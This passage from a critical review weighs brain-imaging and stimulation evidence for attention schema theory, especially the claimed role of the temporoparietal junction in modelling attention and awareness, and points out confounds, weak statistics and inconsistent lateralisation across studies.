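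Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, argue that the three theories are partial views of one mechanism rather than competitors. In this account, the global workspace describes how information gains influence in the brain, and the attention schema explains why people believe that a non-physical experience accompanies it. The combination is coherent, but results that the workspace alone could produce give no reason to add the schema.

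### From "control needs awareness" to "awareness is the control model"

If better experiments confirmed that people control attention to a stimulus well only when they are aware of it, that association would still have several possible explanations. An attention schema could supply both the control and the report of experience. Awareness could instead make information about the stimulus available to a control system that has no model of attention. A strong signal could produce awareness and control separately. Or steady control of attention could give a stimulus time to become conscious.

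The comparison with the arm does not fill the gap in the argument because, as Wilterson and colleagues point out, people adapt their reaching to a gentle force on the arm without being aware of the force. The brain can evidently update a control model using information that never reaches awareness. Wilterson and colleagues answer that attention is a special case, because being unaware of a stimulus amounts to lacking a model of the attention on it. But this is the theory's central claim, so it cannot also serve as evidence for the theory.

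To test the claim directly, experimenters would have to change the brain's model of attention without changing the stimulus or the attention on it. For example, they might find a way to make the brain misjudge where its attention is. If the theory is right, people should then make matching errors in what they report experiencing and in where they move their attention next.

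## Brain imaging of the temporoparietal junction

Attention schema theory proposes that the brain builds a model of its own attention. Graziano's laboratory has looked for this model mainly in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and has expected the right TPJ to matter most. The theory would still hold if the model were somewhere else, so brain scans test the proposed location more than the theory itself. They can also show whether awareness and the control of attention use the same brain tissue.

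### Why the laboratory chose the TPJ

Damage around the TPJ can cause hemispatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space, usually the left after a stroke in the right half of the brain. Loss of sight or movement cannot fully explain neglect. Graziano counts it as evidence that the TPJ is involved in awareness.

Researchers disagree about which damage causes neglect. *Re-evaluating the role of TPJ in attentional control* (Geng and Vossel, 2013) links neglect mainly to damage to the right inferior parietal cortex, which overlaps the TPJ. In one group of stroke patients, the lesions that caused neglect overlapped most in the white matter just beneath the angular gyrus, towards the back of this area. Other researchers attribute neglect to damage to the right superior temporal sulcus, the overall size of the lesion, or the disruption of a whole network.

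The symptoms are ambiguous too, because patients with neglect also fail to shift attention towards the side they ignore. Webb, Igelström and colleagues (2016) concede in *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention*, a scanning study from Graziano's laboratory, that researchers have rarely given these patients tasks that separate awareness from attention. Until they do, neglect is weak evidence that the TPJ has a role in awareness beyond its role in attention.

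The laboratory also looked for the attention schema in the TPJ because this region helps people think about other minds, and the theory links the schema to models of other people's attention. The right TPJ becomes active when people read stories about what someone is thinking (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009, *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*). Damage to the left TPJ can impair the ability to think about other minds. *Impaired spontaneous belief inference following acquired damage to the left posterior temporoparietal junction* (Biervoye, Dricot and colleagues, 2016) describes two patients who took another person's beliefs into account only when explicitly told to say what that person thought or would do.

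### Modelling one's own attention and other people's

Kelly, Webb and colleagues (2014), in *Attributing awareness to oneself and to others*, looked for this overlap in two steps. First, they scanned 50 people judging how aware a cartoon character, Kevin, was of an object next to him. Kevin looked either towards the object or away from it, and his expression either suited the object or did not (for example, he might smile at a burning house). The TPJ on both sides and several areas at the front of the brain responded more when his gaze and expression suggested opposite answers than when they agreed. An averted gaze or an unsuitable expression had no significant effect by itself. However, people took longer to judge the conflicting cases (1.68 seconds against 1.41), so part of the activity may reflect a harder decision.

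One to eight weeks later, 18 of these people returned and pressed a key whenever they saw a dot flash on the left or right of a screen. Kelly and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation, a magnetic pulse that briefly disrupts the brain tissue beneath it. In 13 people, they aimed the pulse at the spot in each person's TPJ that had responded most to the Kevin task. This made detection relatively worse on the side of the screen opposite the stimulated half of the brain (p = .03). In 14 people, a pulse two centimetres further forward had no significant effect of this kind (p = .75).

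This result is valuable because disrupting a region can show that it contributes to a task, while a scan can only show that it is active. But Kelly and colleagues tested each site separately without comparing the two directly, so the evidence that the exact site matters is weak. The pulse may also have drawn attention away from one side, which would make dots on that side harder to detect even if the TPJ had no role of its own in awareness.

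Later scans from the laboratory gave mixed results. In *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021) had 32 people read short stories in which they or someone else either looked for an object (endogenous attention) or happened to notice it (exogenous attention). The researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity which kind of attention a story described. Using the left TPJ, it was right 52.9% of the time, significantly above the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy using the right TPJ, 51.4%, was not significantly above chance. A program trained on stories about oneself and tested on stories about others, or the reverse, scored 51.9% in the left TPJ. This could mean that the brain represents one's own attention and other people's similarly. But similar wording distinguished the two kinds of attention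 in both sets of stories, so the program may have detected the brain's response to words like "notice" instead.

In *Monitoring Attention in Self and Others* (Christian, Nastase and colleagues, 2025), 28 people focused on their breathing and pressed a button when they noticed that their mind had wandered. They also watched a video of a man doing the same exercise and pressed the button when they thought his mind had wandered. For comparison, they counted their own breaths or his and pressed the button at every fifth breath. In the three seconds before a press, the right temporoparietal junction was more active when people were monitoring attention than when they were counting, whether the attention was their own or the man's.

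The two areas of activity overlapped, but the peak was higher in the brain for people's own attention than for the man's. Christian and colleagues could not tell whether this difference was noise or a sign of separate subregions. An earlier scan had appeared to show one region for both reorienting attention and thinking about other minds, but Scholz and colleagues used a higher resolution and found two regions side by side. Overlapping activity could therefore reflect either a shared model of attention or two neighbouring systems.

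### Seen and unseen spots in the scanner

Webb and colleagues looked for activity linked to awareness itself by scanning 25 people doing a version of the masking task from the laboratory's reaction-time study of the same year. People reported the white spot on 27% of trials when the rings came early enough to hide it and on 80% when the rings came later. They also reported a spot on 18% of the trials that had none.

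To check that attention was similar in the two conditions, the experimenters presented a tilted line 180 milliseconds after the spot appeared. People responded faster when the line was on the spot's side, by 25 milliseconds when the rings came late and 17 when they came early. The difference was not significant (p = .21), but the published figures give it a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to 21 milliseconds, so visible spots could have drawn considerably more attention.

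The largest cluster of extra activity for visible spots was in the left TPJ. It contained 390 voxels, the small blocks into which a scanner divides the brain, while two clusters in the right TPJ had 29 and 21. A finer analysis found components in both hemispheres that responded more to visible spots, but no such difference in the intraparietal sulcus, an area that helps direct attention. This is some evidence that the TPJ result did not come from a general increase in attention.

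In *Measuring away an attentional confound?*, Morales, Mouradi and colleagues (2017) objected that matching attention at one moment does not ensure that it is matched over the longer period that functional MRI measures. Functional MRI detects slow changes in blood oxygen, so its signal combines brain activity over a second or more. The laboratory's reaction-time study had shown that attention to seen and unseen spots follows different time courses. Morales and colleagues suggested measuring attention at several delays in the scanner, or manipulating attention and awareness independently.

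Graziano replied that people in the reaction-time study had, on average, attended similarly to seen and unseen spots. He added that in the scanner, some people had attended more to the visible spots and others more to the hidden ones, and these differences did not predict activity in the regions of interest. He also rejected the suggestion that awareness and attention cannot be separated if one affects the other, since anatomists can distinguish the motor cortex from the arm it controls.

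The last point is right, and the similar averages partly answer the objection. But those averages came from different people, tested outside the scanner, and patterns of activity can differ even when averages are equal. If unseen spots make attention less steady, as the theory predicts, the brain may have to do different work in the two conditions even when the average is the same. The check across individuals is also weak, because it includes only 25 people and each person's attention score is noisy.

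Even if attention had been perfectly matched, the displays would still have differed. When the spot was hidden, the rings appeared 50 milliseconds earlier and stayed for about 130 milliseconds instead of 80. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, identify this kind of change in mask timing as a possible confound. They note that researchers have been moving to displays that are identical whether or not people see the stimulus.

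### When the target breaks the prediction

In a 2021 experiment, Wilterson and colleagues compared brain activity when the target appeared on the likely side of the cue and when it appeared on the unlikely side. They did this separately for the 18 people who saw the cue and the 17 who did not. Comparing trials within each group removes any overall difference in brain activity between the groups.

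In the people who saw the cue, the right TPJ responded more when the target appeared on the unlikely side. So did the precuneus and the middle cingulate cortex in both hemispheres, and an area in the left intraparietal sulcus that partly overlapped the left TPJ. In the people who did not see the cue, the right TPJ showed no such response, even when the researchers searched that region alone with a looser threshold of p = .10. When compared directly, the two groups differed significantly in part of the right TPJ. The groups also differed in cue colour and instructions, as they did in the reaction-time comparison.

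Wilterson and colleagues interpret the activity as an error signal. When people see the cue, the brain predicts where attention should go and moves it there. If the target then appears on the other side, the prediction was wrong, and the TPJ becomes active while the brain corrects its model of attention. People who do not see the cue make no such prediction, so there is no error to correct. Conscious surprise cannot explain the result, because nobody in the analysis had noticed that the target was more likely to appear on one side.

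The established explanation, that the TPJ helps to reorient attention when something relevant appears in an unexpected place, predicts the same result. People who saw the cue had moved their attention to the likely side, so they had to move it back when the target appeared on the other side. The other group's reaction times showed no sign that they had shifted their attention in advance. If their attention was still on the cue, both possible target positions were equally far away, so a target on the unlikely side required no extra reorienting.

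Wilterson and colleagues reply that shifts of exogenous attention do not activate the TPJ by themselves. They argue that the cue attracted attention whenever it appeared, yet they found no significant right TPJ response to its onset in either group. But they inferred the cue's effect on attention from their 2020 experiments. The target also followed the cue by half a second on every trial, too soon for functional MRI to separate the two responses cleanly. And the reorienting explanation concerns unexpected stimuli that matter to the task, so it does not require a response to every flash. A target on the unlikely side fits that description much better than the cue does.

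A better argument for the error signal is that the right TPJ also responds to a rare stimulus in the centre of the screen, where attention does not have to move. A recent brain stimulation study also gives the error signal some support. In *Contextual Updating in Attentional Orienting Relies on the Right Temporoparietal Junction*, Parisi, Mazzi and colleagues (2026) applied magnetic pulses to the right TPJ from 250 milliseconds after a target appeared. An arrow pointed to the target's side on 75% of trials. Stimulation did not change how much a correct arrow helped people or a wrong one hindered them, which suggests that they could still reorient. But it did disrupt the way each trial normally affects the next. For example, people normally rely less on an arrow when the previous one was misleading.

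The timing leaves some doubt because people may already have reoriented by 250 milliseconds. Parisi and colleagues also excluded six of their 24 recruits because the influence of one trial on the next was too weak or reversed under sham stimulation. Selecting people by their results in one condition can exaggerate the effect there, so this may have created some of the difference between real and sham stimulation. There is also recent evidence for reorienting. *High-definition transcranial direct current stimulation of the right inferior parietal* (Erker, Arif and colleagues, 2025) tested weak electrical stimulation in 39 adults and found that stimulating the right side altered activity in areas that serve reorienting.

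Even if the TPJ updates a model, it need not be a model of attention. Parisi and colleagues describe the updating of expectations about the cues and targets on the screen. Wilterson and colleagues reject this reading of their own data because the hidden cue predicted the target as well as the visible one did, yet the right TPJ did not respond when the cue was hidden. Their argument assumes that the hidden cue gave the right TPJ equally good information, which may not be true.

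A model that the brain uses to control attention should also influence the areas that direct it. *Neural dynamics of visuospatial endogenous attention* (2026), which tracked brain activity with light, found that the left intraparietal sulcus influenced the right TPJ after the target appeared. The right TPJ did not influence any other area in the analysis, so it probably did little to steer these ordinary shifts of attention. This is not what the theory would lead us to expect, although one negative finding from an indirect measure cannot settle the matter.

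The hidden cue did have an effect elsewhere, in the left angular gyrus and an area at the front of the left hemisphere, which both responded more when the target appeared on the unlikely side. This shows that the brain had registered the relationship between the unseen cue and the target, even though the cue did not speed up reactions. Wilterson and colleagues did not expect this and suggest that another mechanism may take over without awareness. The finding complicates a simple link between the TPJ and awareness, because many researchers count the angular gyrus as part of the TPJ. The published coordinates of the angular gyrus response are also very close to those of the left TPJ site that responded in the Kevin task, although the two studies mapped the brain differently and the match is only rough.

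The statistics are also a reason for caution. To find active areas, Wilterson and colleagues first kept every point on the brain's surface that reached p = .05, then discarded clusters small enough to arise easily by chance. The right TPJ cluster measured 403 square millimetres, and the minimum was 337. With such a lenient first threshold, weak, scattered activity can join into a large cluster, and the exact location of the activity is uncertain. Christian and colleagues used a stricter first threshold of p = .005. When comparing the 2021 groups, the researchers also searched only the right TPJ. This was reasonable because they had predicted an effect there, but it made the result easier to obtain.

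The laboratory's studies do not agree on which side of the brain matters more:

| Study | Comparison | Left TPJ | Right TPJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Conflicting or consistent signs of Kevin's awareness | Active | Active |
| Webb and colleagues | Visible or hidden spot | Active (largest cluster) | Active (small clusters) |
| Guterstam and colleagues | Endogenous or exogenous attention in stories | Above chance | Not significant |
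| Wilterson and colleagues, cue seen | Target on unlikely or likely side | Partial overlap with an active area | Active |
| Wilterson and colleagues, cue hidden | Target on unlikely or likely side | Angular gyrus active | Not significant |
| Christian and colleagues, own attention | Monitoring or counting | Active | Active |
| Christian and colleagues, another's attention | Monitoring or counting | Not significant | Active |

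The tasks differ, so they need not activate the same areas. But the prediction about the TPJ is easy to confirm if activity on either side counts as support. The study that most directly compared visible and hidden stimuli found much more activity on the left, whereas neglect usually follows damage on the right.

### Brain activity without a report

When people report whether they saw something, they also have to judge, remember and respond, so a scan that compares seen and unseen stimuli may pick up brain activity from these processes too. Webb and colleagues asked about the spot after every trial, so the TPJ activity they found could come partly from deciding on the answer. The 2021 experiment is better in this respect because people reported only the target's tilt during the scan.

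Other laboratories have tried to study awareness without requiring people to report what they saw. In one functional MRI study, 65 people watched for faint faces that they could see about half the time. They had to report faces in some parts of the screen and could ignore those in others. The researchers used changes in pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements to estimate which of the ignorable faces people had seen. About three seconds after a face appeared, parts of the inferior parietal cortex were more active for seen faces than for unseen ones, with or without a report. By six seconds, the increase towards the front of this area persisted only when people had to report, and activity towards the back had fallen below the level for unseen faces.

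Some activity near the TPJ therefore does not depend on reporting. But this activity was part of a large network that included visual cortex, the thalamus and much of the frontal lobe, so the study gives no reason to single out the TPJ. The study also did not hold attention constant. People may have seen a face because they were more alert or were already attending to the right place, and the eye measurements can reflect alertness as well as awareness.

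Electrodes inside the brain can record activity much more precisely than a scanner. Surgeons place them in people with epilepsy to find the source of their seizures, and researchers can test these patients while the electrodes are in place. Stockart and colleagues reviewed 37 articles that used this method and report that researchers still disagree about which brain areas are essential to conscious perception. They note that the electrodes often miss much of the parietal lobe, which limits what researchers can learn about the TPJ from these recordings.
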